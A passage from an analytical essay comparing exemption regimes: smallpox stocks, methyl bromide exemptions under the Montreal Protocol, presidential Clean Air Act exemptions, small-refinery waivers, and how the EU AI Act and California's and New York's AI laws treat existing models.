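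The American Society for Microbiology objects that the line between the two categories is ambiguous and the penalty for misjudging it is high. Wain-Hobson dismisses this because most of the seven outcomes resemble a list in a 2004 report on research security. He also welcomes the review of uncertain cases, since no list can anticipate every experiment. But familiarity with the outcomes does not resolve the society's objection, which is about probability. To determine whether a project is banned or goes to review, a scientist has to decide whether it carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome or only a non-trivial one, and the policy gives no numbers for either phrase.

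Agency guidance could narrow the uncertainty. The policy sets the deadline for that guidance at 120 days (November 17, 2026) in one passage and 180 days (January 16, 2027) in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier deadline. It also repeats the 90-day deadline for setting up the independent body, which fell on October 18.

In mid-November 2026, institutions were still waiting for NIH's guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, advised them to keep watching for it and described the flagged NIH projects as paused. The list's latest notice is dated November 16, the day before the earlier deadline. NIH had said it would process the flagged projects only once both the guidance and the review body were in place, so the new review had not restarted any of them some 17 months after the suspension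 began. For now, the policy operates as a moratorium on both categories at NIH, and its eventual approval rate is unknown.

### Smallpox and the postponed sunset date

Governments agreed to exempt a small stock of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, from destruction, but then could not agree on when to end the exemption. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. Two authorised stocks remain, at the CDC in Atlanta and at the Vector institute near Novosibirsk, Russia.

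In 1996 the Assembly set June 30, 1999 as the date for destroying both stocks. When the date approached, it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it extended the permission again, without a new date. In 2011 it reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but still did not say when, so the exemption lasts until governments agree to end it.

Those who want to keep the virus argue that scientists need it to test drugs and vaccines against an outbreak, which might come from a hidden stock or a rebuilt virus. Those who want it destroyed reply that each stock could itself cause an outbreak. The ability to rebuild viruses makes a future need for countermeasures more plausible, but it also means that destroying the stocks would neither remove the danger completely nor put the virus permanently out of researchers' reach.

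The WHO Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research reviews proposals to work with the live virus. It is less exposed to the referral problem than P3CO was, because only two laboratories may hold the virus and an unreviewed project elsewhere would break the rules. However, the research it approves can become a reason to keep the virus stocks. As long as the World Health Assembly ties their destruction to the completion of essential research, each new project that the committee accepts as essential delays their destruction. Independent reviewers are also hard to find in such a small field. One member since 2018 has also taken part in US government preparations for smallpox, according to a biography published by the National Academies.

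Records of even a stock this closely controlled can be incomplete. In July 2014, a few months before the funding pause, staff clearing a storeroom on the NIH campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed or handed over decades earlier. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for recreating an eradicated agent, but it does not require the government to destroy the stock in Atlanta.

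## Exemptions under a falling quantity limit: methyl bromide

The remaining smallpox stocks stay exempt until governments agree to destroy them. Each exemption from the ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide gas, instead covered a set amount for a specific year and lapsed unless governments agreed on a new one.

Growers put methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill insects, worms, fungi and weeds. Fumigators also use it on stored food, timber and buildings. About half of the gas put into soil escapes into the air, according to *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Morrissey 2006), a report for the US Congress. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks the gas down, and the products destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation.

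In 1992, governments added methyl bromide to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Developed countries froze their consumption at the 1991 level, then cut it to 25% below that level in 1999, 50% below in 2001 and 70% below in 2003. They were to end it in 2005, and developing countries had until 2015. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a farmer's use of old stock does not count.

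Two exemptions mattered most. The critical use exemption served mainly farmers who had no workable substitute, and other governments had to approve the amount. The quarantine and pre-shipment exemption covers treatments that stop pests from spreading through trade, and has no quantity limit.

### From a grower's application to a yearly amount

A US grower who wanted methyl bromide for the 2015 season had to apply to EPA by August 29, 2012. Each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. The US government reviewed the applications and combined those it accepted into a national request, called a nomination. A use qualified only if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption", the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment, and existing stocks were insufficient.

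The nomination then went to the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of experts that advises the treaty's members (the parties). The Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference* gives the timetable. Governments submitted nominations by January 24, answered the committee's questions in March and received a recommendation in May. A government that disagreed could send more evidence in August, and the committee gave its final advice in October. The parties then decided at their annual meeting, and EPA issued a rule to carry out their decision.

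The burden of proof stayed with the nominating government. If a request lacked enough information, the committee marked it "unable to assess" and asked for more. To judge an alternative's feasibility, the committee considered whether growers could buy enough of it, what it cost, and how it would change yields and net revenue. Where local rules barred an alternative, the committee treated it as unavailable. It could also recommend granting part of a request, for example to give growers time to switch.

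Two practices helped push the authorised amounts down. The parties asked governments to avoid any increase in consumption except in unforeseen circumstances. The committee also compared each continuing request with the last amount approved, so each cut became the starting point for the next round. Amounts could still rise, as Israel's did from 880 tonnes in 2006 to 967 in 2007.

Reapplying every year takes a lot of work. The US request for 2010 covered 15 crops or uses, each with its own chapter, and the chapters listed in EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* total almost 700 pages.

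### The US amounts, 2005 to 2017

The table gives the US amounts as a share of the 1991 baseline of about 25,500 tonnes. The percentages up to 2013, and the 2014 nomination, come from EPA. The tonnages come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), and the remaining percentages are calculated from those tonnages.

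| Year | Nominated (% of baseline) | Authorised (% of baseline) | Authorised (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 8,082 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 6,749 |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 5,356 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 4,262 |
| 2010 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 3,235 |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 2,055 |
| 2012 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 994 |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 562 |
| 2014 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 442 |
| 2015 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 377 |
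| 2016 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 235 |
| 2017 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

EPA's figures for nominations do not always match other records. The tonnage the panel lists for 2008 works out to 25% of the baseline rather than EPA's 23%, and the US first asked for 15.7% for 2010.

From 2005 to 2016 the parties authorised 88% of the tonnage that the US requested, close to the 85% approval rate for US export licences. Yet the authorised amount fell by more than 97%. A 12% cut each year would alone have left about a quarter of the 2005 amount in 2016, so most of the decline came from smaller requests. EPA attributed the smaller requests partly to new alternatives on the market. The review itself may also have reduced requests, because a government has little reason to request an amount it expects to be refused.

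The last US exemption, for 2016, covered California strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. The US asked for 3.24 tonnes for 2017, but the parties authorised none.

### The dispute over large requests and stockpiles

The first US request was the largest from any developed country. The US was authorised 37% of its baseline for 2005, more than the 30% the treaty had allowed it in 2003 and 2004, the last two years before the ban. At the parties' meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, some delegates questioned whether the US needed so much, and the parties put off the decision. They approved most of the request in 2004. Negotiators warned the US to expect about 27% for 2006, but it received 32%.

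US companies also held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the whole exemption for the following year, so critics could fairly ask why anyone needed to make more. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a stockpile may not meet the need because its private owners may not sell to the growers who qualify, and suppliers need some reserve for emergencies. The parties partly accepted the critics' point and required about a quarter of the US amount for 2007 to come from stocks. By EPA's count, the stockpile had shrunk to 158 tonnes by 2014.

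The table may exaggerate how quickly growers switched to alternatives, because those who used old stock could reduce their requests without switching. On the other hand, the US reported using only 7,170 of the 9,553 tonnes authorised for 2005.

Environmental groups and some governments wanted the exemptions to end quickly. Repeated exemptions can discourage growers from trying substitutes, as emergency pesticide authorisations can, and they leave the makers of substitutes with fewer customers. The European record gives this argument some support. The parties authorised 4,393 tonnes for the European Community in 2005, 245 in 2008 and none from 2009, when they still authorised 4,262 for the US. Southern European farmers also grow strawberries and tomatoes, two of the main crops in the US requests. The gap suggests that some US growers could have switched sooner, but it does not show how many,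 because pests, soils and permitted pesticides differ between the two regions.

The exemption may also have kept the largest user in the treaty. Morrissey reports that President Bush and some members of Congress considered withdrawing when other governments challenged the US requests. A House bill would have supported continued production whether or not the parties approved. Farmers complained that competitors in Mexico, Brazil and China could use the gas until 2015. After US negotiators made some compromises, other governments became more receptive, and the US stayed.

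Nobody can know whether the US would have left the treaty without the exemption. It had a reason to stay, since by leaving it would have lost the right to export methyl bromide to treaty members. But if the threat was real, the exemption should be compared with a treaty that did not bind the largest user, and by that standard a few thousand extra tonnes a year, falling steadily, was a small concession.

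### The last users

Worldwide, requests fell from 18,700 tonnes in more than 140 nominations for 2005 to 2.85 tonnes in a single nomination for 2025. In 2022 only Australia, Canada and South Africa applied. Australia and Canada wanted the gas for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to fruit growers, and South Africa wanted it to kill insects in houses. The committee first marked both strawberry requests "unable to assess" and recommended 19 of the 20 tonnes South Africa requested.

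By then researchers had found feasible alternatives for virtually every use, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2022 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2022), but regulations often kept growers from using them. Canada's remaining user was on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government rejected the other main fumigants to protect groundwater. The plants could be grown without soil, but this was costly and difficult to do on a large scale.

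Yearly reviews did not always reduce the amount authorised for such users. Canada's stayed at 5.261 tonnes from 2015 to 2020. Australia's stayed between 28.98 and 29.79 tonnes from 2015 to 2023. Australia asked for 14.49 tonnes for 2024, but the parties authorised none. South Africa's last exemption was for 2023.

Canada received the last exemption, 2.85 tonnes for 2025, under the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which also records its commitment not to apply for 2026. No government applied in 2026. Exemptions had continued for 20 years past the original deadline for developed countries, and they ended without the need for a vote to abolish them.

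### The exemption without a cap

A quarantine treatment keeps a pest out of a place where it is not yet established. A pre-shipment treatment clears pests from goods just before export, to meet official requirements. The treaty exempts both because invasive insects can destroy crops and forests, and a single infested cargo can introduce them. Governments must report how much they use but do not need the other parties' approval, and the exemption has no end date.

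The table compares the amounts that the parties authorised for critical uses worldwide with reported consumption for quarantine and pre-shipment.

| Year | Critical uses authorised (tonnes) | Quarantine and pre-shipment consumption (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | about 10,000 |
| 2015 | 745 | about 10,000 |
| 2021 | 70 | about 10,400 |
| 2022 | 44 | 8,126 |
| 2023 | 53 | 7,968 |
| 2024 | 4 | about 8,000 |

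The 2005 critical-use figure excludes developing countries, which did not need exemptions until 2015. The quarantine figures for 2005 and 2015 are based on a statement by the Ozone Secretariat (2023), the treaty's administrative office, that consumption had stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades. The 2021 figure is derived from the developing countries' share in the same report, and the 2022 figure comes from the Ozone Secretariat (2024).

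The total held steady despite large changes within countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat (2019), some governments had together cut about 3,500 tonnes, but increases elsewhere offset these cuts. Consumption trended downwards in developed countries and upwards in developing ones.

The uncapped exemption is now the main known source of emissions from human use. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) estimates that 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year reach the atmosphere from quarantine, pre-shipment and unknown sources. Atmospheric concentrations fell while governments phased out the other uses, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019. Reported totals may be too low. Scientists have found unexplained emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year from China, and surveys have found methyl bromide being used where no exemption applies.

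### How much of the difference the cap explains

The two exemptions differ in more than their limits, so the cap cannot explain the whole gap. A strawberry grower can change fumigants once the new product is legal and affordable. An exporter often cannot, because the importing country chooses the treatment. India, for example, requires methyl bromide fumigation of logs from Uruguay. A substitute that fails on a farm may ruin a harvest, but one that fails at a port may let in a pest that nobody can remove.

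However, alternatives exist for much of the exempt trade. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel considers several treatments at least as effective as methyl bromide for pre-shipment uses, and safer for people. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging from 2012 to 2014 but only 2 tonnes in 2023, after switching to heat. New Zealand's reported consumption fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024. Its fumigators switched to another gas in ships' holds, and stricter national rules made them capture the methyl bromide they still used, which made it more expensive and made stripping the bark from logs more attractive. Part of New Zealand's reduction came from moving fumigation abroad, since some logs are now fumigated on arrival in India. But these cases show that national pressure can reduce quarantine use even though the treaty does not require it.

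Nursery soil allows a closer comparison, because the same kind of use fell under different exemptions in different countries. Only the US classes soil fumigation for nursery crops as a quarantine use. Nurseries elsewhere had to go through the critical use process, and those in Australia and Canada have now lost their exemptions. US nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes under the quarantine exemption in 2009. The amount seems to have fallen since, but the committee has no accurate figure because the reporting rules for quarantine uses are lighter. The US also included some nurseries in its critical-use requests. Even so, a use that the parties ended elsewhere could continue in the US, largely because of how the government classified it.

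This classification seems to have mattered in California. Growers there put about 2.7 million pounds (1,220 tonnes) of methyl bromide into field soil in 2015, according to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation (2024). The critical use exemption for the entire country that year was 377 tonnes. Even if California had used all of that and the 158 tonnes left in the national stockpile in 2014, the total would cover less than half of its use. Most of the rest probably came under the quarantine exemption. California's soil use had fallen by about 55% since 2007, while the national critical-use amount had fallen by 94%. The department expected a sharp drop from 2017, when the strawberry exemption ended, but said some field fumigation would continue under the quarantine exemption.

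Critical uses had a cap, a yearly expiry and an outside review, so it is impossible to tell from their record how much each contributed. The EU's emergency pesticide authorisations are partly comparable because they are also short-lived, expiring within months. But they have no overall cap, and the government that receives the request also grants it. Member states have issued many of them repeatedly. The US government, by contrast, had to persuade other governments every year, including some whose farmers had already given up methyl bromide.

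## Exemptions granted by political officials

Outside experts reviewed requests for methyl bromide exemptions, and other governments had to approve them. In March 2025, by contrast, the owner of an American chemical plant could email a request for an exemption from toxic air pollution limits, and only the president had to approve it.

According to EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*, section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from any limit on hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury or benzene, for up to two years. The technology to meet the limit must be unavailable, and the exemption must be in the interests of national security. The president can extend an exemption for up to two more years and can renew it. The section does not cap the number of exempt plants or the amount they may emit. It applies to plants of any age,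 unlike the exemption in New Source Review.

A president is in some ways well placed to decide, because national security is partly a matter of priorities and he sees intelligence that a panel of engineers does not. He also answers to voters and can act within days in an emergency. But whether a pollution control exists and works on a particular furnace is a technical question that EPA's staff had recently studied. They took nearly two and a half years to turn a draft rule for copper smelters into a final one, using air-monitoring data and comments from residents and companies, according to ProPublica's *Trump exempted some of the biggest polluters from air quality rules*.

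### The inbox and the proclamations

On March 12, 2025, EPA invited companies to request exemptions from nine rules that it had issued in 2024 under President Biden and was reconsidering. Companies had until March 31 to email their requests. No president had previously used the power to grant such exemptions.

ProPublica obtained at least 3,000 pages of the resulting emails. Scrubgrass Reclamation Company runs a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and supplies much of its electricity to bitcoin mining. The company wrote that keeping compliance costs low mattered for national security, and President Trump approved its request 11 days later. Formosa Plastics asked for more time to design and install equipment at its Louisiana plant and noted that its plastic is used in blood bags. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan argued that the new rule would cost its Arizona copper smelter hundreds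 of millions of dollars and barely reduce emissions. The president approved that request too, although cost is not part of the legal test.

The White House did not consult EPA's scientists. EPA says it only forwarded the emails and played no role in the decisions. Internal messages described in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Political Appointees Scrambled to Offer Free Pass to Pollute* (2025) show that a political appointee, the former energy lobbyist Aaron Szabo, led the design of the process, while some career staff did not know about it. *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026) reports that he also helped handle the requests. EPA may still have played no role in the final decisions, but its political appointees did more than forward emails.

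The table lists the exemptions by industry. Most of the shares come from *A Free Pass to Polluters* by NRDC, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions. The figures for chemical plants, sterilizers and coke plants come from E&E News' *Greens challenge EPA air pollution passes*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump* and Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Steel Mill Emissions Exemption Targeted in New Lawsuit* (2025).

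| Date of exemption | Plants exempted | Share of the industry |
|---|---|---|
| April and July 2025 | 71 coal power plants | One-third |
| July 2025 | 50 chemical plants and refineries | One-quarter of chemical manufacturers |
| July 2025 | 40 sterilizers of medical equipment | Nearly half |
| July 2025 | Taconite (iron ore) processors | All |
| October 2025 | 1 copper smelter | One of two |
| November 2025 | Nearly a dozen coke plants | All |
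| July 2026 | 20 more chemical plants | Up to one-tenth |

The president signed the last of these exemptions on July 13, 2026, two days before chemical plants had to start meeting parts of the new rule (Saad 2026, *Pair of Kentucky chemical plants exempted from EPA rule*). By October 2026, exemptions covered 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, by Lipton and Joselow's count. About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of them.

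### Why there is no approval rate

The approval rate for these exemptions is unknown because the government has not published the number of requests. According to Truthout's *New Lawsuit Challenges Trump's Exemptions for Polluters*, hundreds of companies requested them. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Pollution Pass Map* covers more than 500 facilities subject to the nine rules, but notes that EPA has not released data on all the applicants.

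Even with the full set of emails, it would be unclear what counts as a request. The sterilization company Sterigenics requested exemptions for nine plants in one message, and two trade groups asked for a blanket exemption for about 640 member companies. The administration later decided that each company had to apply for itself. Refusals are just as hard to count. ProPublica found few apparent denials, but the administration had published no decisions for makers of tires, steel and lime, which had about 55 plants between them. It may have refused those requests or not yet decided them, or Congress may have made them unnecessary by repealing the tire rule.

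Sterilizers come closest to being an exception. About 40 of the country's roughly 90 plants asked for an exemption, and about 40 received one. Even if nearly every applicant succeeded, the other 50 or so plants, more than half the industry, still had to meet the new limits.

The nine rules cover more than 500 facilities, so the 202 exemptions amount to at most about 40% of them. This percentage doesn't measure the pollution involved, and the rules differ in importance. EPA expected the chemical rule to cut toxic emissions by more than 6,200 tons a year, according to Chemical Processing's *Trump Grants Two-Year EPA Regulatory Relief for Certain Chemical Manufacturers* (2026), and to cut the related cancer risk near the plants by 96%, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026).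 It valued the measurable health benefits of the coal rule at a fairly modest $79 million for 2028. Accidents are also a poor measure of the harm exemptions cause. In April 2026 a faulty valve at an exempt sterilizer in Virginia released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, a cancer-causing gas, when its state permit allows 400 pounds a year, but the valve might also have failed under the new rule.

At first, the public did not know who had received exemptions. The president announced the first group on April 8, 2025, without saying how many plants it covered. EPA published the list of 68 plants six days later, after the Environmental Defense Fund had filed a records request. Another group sued for the applicants' names that June, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks List of Polluters Asking Trump for Clean Air Act Exemptions* (2025). Some of the emails became public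 in July through a Sierra Club request, according to Northey and Reilly's *These companies sidestepped EPA regs with a keystroke* (2025).

The proclamations also contain mistakes. One appears to place a Louisiana plant in Alabama and exempts an Alabama plant that may not exist. These errors are small, but they could leave residents and inspectors unsure which limits apply to a plant. The missing reasons are a more lasting problem. Unlike the methyl bromide committee, officials will have little to compare a new request with if an owner asks for an extension in two years.

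### Whether the technology existed

The July 2026 proclamation claims that no commercially viable technology exists to meet the chemical rule. The White House has also argued that the 2024 rules could force plants to close or to spend heavily on equipment that might still not meet the limits, according to KBIA's *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits* (2026). On national security, the White House cites chemicals used in semiconductors and weapons, the supply of sterile medical equipment, and the risk of depending on foreign manufacturers.

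Objectors reply that the technology was already in use. NRDC's *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al* cites EPA evidence that most coal plants had it, including most of the exempt ones. Sarah Buckley, an NRDC lawyer, told Saad that parts of the chemical rule require only closer checks for leaks and better maintenance. Lipton and Joselow, whose newspaper reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents, also conclude that the equipment was readily available and that companies gave little detail to support their security claims.

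The administration still requires chemical plants without an exemption to meet the rule, which weakens its claim that no usable technology exists. It is more plausible that some plants could not fit the equipment or install it in time, and Formosa made this kind of argument. A technical board could have separated these plants from those that mainly wanted to save money. The proclamations made the same finding for every plant on a list, so outsiders cannot use them to tell the two groups apart.

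The government also describes the relief as limited. Exempt chemical plants must still meet the previous standards, last updated in 2006, and the exemptions expire. For coal plants, however, permanent relief followed the temporary exemption. They received the exemption more than two years before the new mercury limits would have applied in 2027, and EPA repealed those limits in February 2026. Ameren, which owns a large exempt coal plant in Missouri, told KBIA that the exemption saved its customers from paying for work that "ultimately proved unnecessary". The work was unnecessary because EPA repealed the rule. Other companies had already started installing controls, and the repeal gives them a reason to wait longer next time.

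### The lawsuits

Community and environmental groups have sued five times, and four of the cases have been combined, according to ProPublica. The lead case concerns the 50 chemical plants and refineries exempted in July 2025. The groups argue that the president exceeded his authority because the technology was available and the law does not allow sweeping exemptions.

In May 2026 the government replied that the courts may not review the president's finding at all. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act lists which decisions people can challenge and leaves this one out. It adds that the president must report each exemption to Congress, and that this suggests Congress meant to supervise the power itself. If the court reviews the exemptions, the government wants it to consider only whether the president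 brazenly exceeded an unambiguous law.

The text gives some support to the argument based on Congress's role, but a report to Congress is a weak check. To end an exemption against the president's wishes, Congress would have to pass a law, which he could veto. In April 2026 two Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff, introduced a bill that would require Congress to consent before an exemption takes effect. Judicial review can provide more of a check, as the EU's lead chromate case showed. The decision in that case depended on whether alternatives existed, which is close to the question the US government wants to keep out of court.

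Delay also favours the government, because the exemptions remain in force while the litigation continues. In the separate case over the coal plants, Judge Paul Friedman paused proceedings in September 2025 because EPA was reconsidering the underlying rule, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The groups objected that such pauses would let the administration escape review indefinitely, but in November he refused to lift the pause. EPA then repealed the rule, which may make the case moot, though it was still open in July 2026. In the lead case, both sides have asked Friedman to rule without a trial, and NRDC lists the litigation as active.

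### Small refineries and a change of president

Exemptions for small oil refineries show how much decisions can change when officials change but the statute does not. They are evidence only about discretion, because they concern a fuel mandate rather than a dangerous technology. The US renewable fuel standard requires refiners to blend fuels such as ethanol into petrol and diesel or buy credits from others who do. A small refinery can ask EPA to excuse it for a year because of "disproportionate economic hardship". EPA, whose head is a political appointee, decides after consulting the Energy Department.

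In 2019, under the first Trump administration, EPA exempted 31 refineries for the 2018 fuel year. A court later sent those decisions back to the agency. In April 2022, under President Biden, EPA reconsidered the 31 petitions along with a few others for the same year and denied all 36. EPA's later published decisions moved back toward granting exemptions.

| Decision | President | Petitions decided | Granted in full or in part |
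|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Biden | 36 | 0 |
| June 2022 | Biden | 69 | 0 |
| July 2023 | Biden | 26 | 0 |
| August 2025 | Trump | 175 | 140 |
| November 2025 | Trump | 16 | 14 |

The approval rate rose from zero in the three Biden-era decisions to 81% in the two from 2025. The refineries' finances cannot explain a change that large, especially since many of the petitions were the same. Under Biden, EPA rejected every petition on the grounds that refineries recover the cost of credits through higher fuel prices, so the mandate could not cause the hardship that the law requires for an exemption. In 2025 the agency went back to judging refineries individually with the Energy Department's scoring system, and more than half of the exemptions it granted were only partial.

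The reversal had a legal cause as well as a political one. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out most of the 2022 denials, so EPA would have had to change its approach under any president. But the court did not tell EPA how many petitions to grant, and the earlier change, from 31 exemptions to none for the same fuel year, came from a new interpretation of the same statutory text.

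## How AI laws treat models already on the market

The small-refinery statute left each exemption to officials, so the results changed with the administration. AI laws mostly decide in advance how to treat existing models, through dates and definitions. The European Union gives developers extra time to bring older models into line. US state laws place most duties on the developer, however old its models are, and require a new report when it releases or substantially changes a model.

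### The dates in Article 111

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates both models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many tasks. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A system counts as high-risk if it has one of the uses the act lists or serves as a safety part in certain regulated products. *Article 111* covers models and systems that were on the market before the rules applied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed several of the article's dates in July 2026, but not those for general-purpose models.

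| Already on the market or in use | Cut-off date | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | After a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | After a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | August 2, 2030, at the latest |
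| AI in the EU's large border, visa and police databases | August 2, 2027 | December 31, 2030 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark the output) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

None of this extra time covers the practices that the act bans outright, which are illegal however old the system is.

The exemption for general-purpose models ends on a set date, even if nobody changes the model. A private firm's high-risk system loses its exemption only if it is modified, so it can stay exempt indefinitely. Congress gave old coal plants the same kind of exemption.

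The 2026 amendment also enlarged the exempt group. The original text exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026. When legislators postponed the high-risk rules, they also moved this cut-off date, which gave suppliers another 16 months to release exempt systems for listed uses and another 24 months for systems in regulated products. The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That justifies starting the rules later, but it does not explain why systems released during the delay should be permanently exempt.

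New copies of an old system can also be exempt. A recital to the amendment (an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own) ties the cut-off to the date of the first unit. A supplier could therefore sell one copy of a hiring program on December 1, 2027, and thousands more in 2030, without certification, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption for old chemicals also worked this way. The effect could be larger with software, because another copy costs almost nothing to make.

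The trigger may limit this growth, since a supplier that never updates its product will probably lose customers. How much it does so depends on what counts as a significant change. The 2024 act equates this with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the supplier did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. But an exempt system may never have had such an assessment, so there may be no plan to compare the change with. If a supplier replaces the language model inside its hiring program with a newer one, the program may behave very differently even though its screens and stated purpose stay the same. Regulators would have good reason to call that a significant change, but the text of the act does not settle whether it is one.

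### What the Commission asks of older models

The duties for general-purpose models cover technical documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with building weapons. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A developer that released a model after August 2, 2025 had to comply from the start, although the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. The developer of an older model has until August 2, 2027 to comply, a year after enforcement begins. The deadline depends on when the developer placed the model on the EU market, so a company that trained a model in early 2025, used it only internally and released it that autumn gets no extra time.

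The European Commission explains how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Developers do not have to retrain an older model, or make it "unlearn" material, where that is not feasible. If information about the training data is missing, they must disclose and justify the gap, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains.

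This relief fits Shavell's argument about refitting costs. Nobody can keep better records of a training run that ended two years ago, and repeating the run could cost a great deal. But the argument doesn't extend to risk testing, because evaluators can test an old model for dangerous abilities at roughly the cost of testing a new one. A two-year extension is therefore easier to defend for the paperwork than for the safety assessment.

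Companies may also withdraw some models before the extension ends in August 2027 and never bring them into compliance. If a model was offered only through the company's own servers, withdrawing it removes most of the danger. Withdrawing an open-weight model reduces the danger much less, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep running them.

### A model released in June 2025 and fine-tuned in 2026

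Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and released it in the EU in June 2025. In 2026 someone fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to improve or redirect its abilities. Whether the result counts as a new model depends on who fine-tuned it and how much computation they used.

The guidelines treat all the original developer's work on a model after the main training run, including work done after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another firm becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, here 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission describes this fraction as indicative.

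| Work done in 2026 | Status under the guidelines | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer fine-tunes with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations | Same model | August 2, 2027 |
| Another firm fine-tunes with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations | The firm does not become a provider | The original developer keeps its 2027 deadline |
| Another firm fine-tunes with 4 × 10²⁵ operations | New model, with that firm as provider | On release |
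| Original developer trains a successor from scratch | New model | On release |

In the third case, the firm's duties on documentation, copyright and training data cover only its own changes.

Computation is easy to measure, and a clear line keeps thousands of small firms from accidentally becoming regulated providers. But computation is a poor measure of danger. A firm can remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original computation, far below the one-third threshold. The original developer can also fine-tune the model to be considerably more capable and still keep the 2027 deadline, but it gains at most two years, unlike the owner of an exempt coal plant.

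### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their frontier models, with no exception for models released before 2026.

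California's transparency report, by contrast, covers only a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the developer must publish it before or when deploying the model. A model that was on the market in 2025 and has not changed since needs no report, so the public may learn how the company manages risk in general without seeing an assessment of that particular model.

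SB 53 does not define how much change to a model counts as substantial. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide, so each company in effect sets its own threshold for modification. Leaving the initial decision to developers avoids some of the disputes seen under New Source Review, but developers have an interest in setting a high threshold. Publishing the frameworks is a partial check, because outsiders can compare companies' criteria.

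California's definition of a frontier model adds a trigger that developers cannot set. It counts the computation used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. In the example above, the original model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. Fine-tuning in 2026 brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, which would bring the model under California's law as a frontier model, although the same fine-tuning leaves its EU deadline unchanged.

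SB 53 also covers models, old and new, that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the chance that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. The EU act mostly leaves out models that a company keeps for internal work, because it depends on placement on the market.

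In 2026, New York legislators amended the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, to adopt much of California's structure. Like California's law, it requires large developers to have a framework for all their frontier models and a report for new or substantially modified ones. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state office if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Because the requirement covers operating a model, a company that releases nothing new still has to file.

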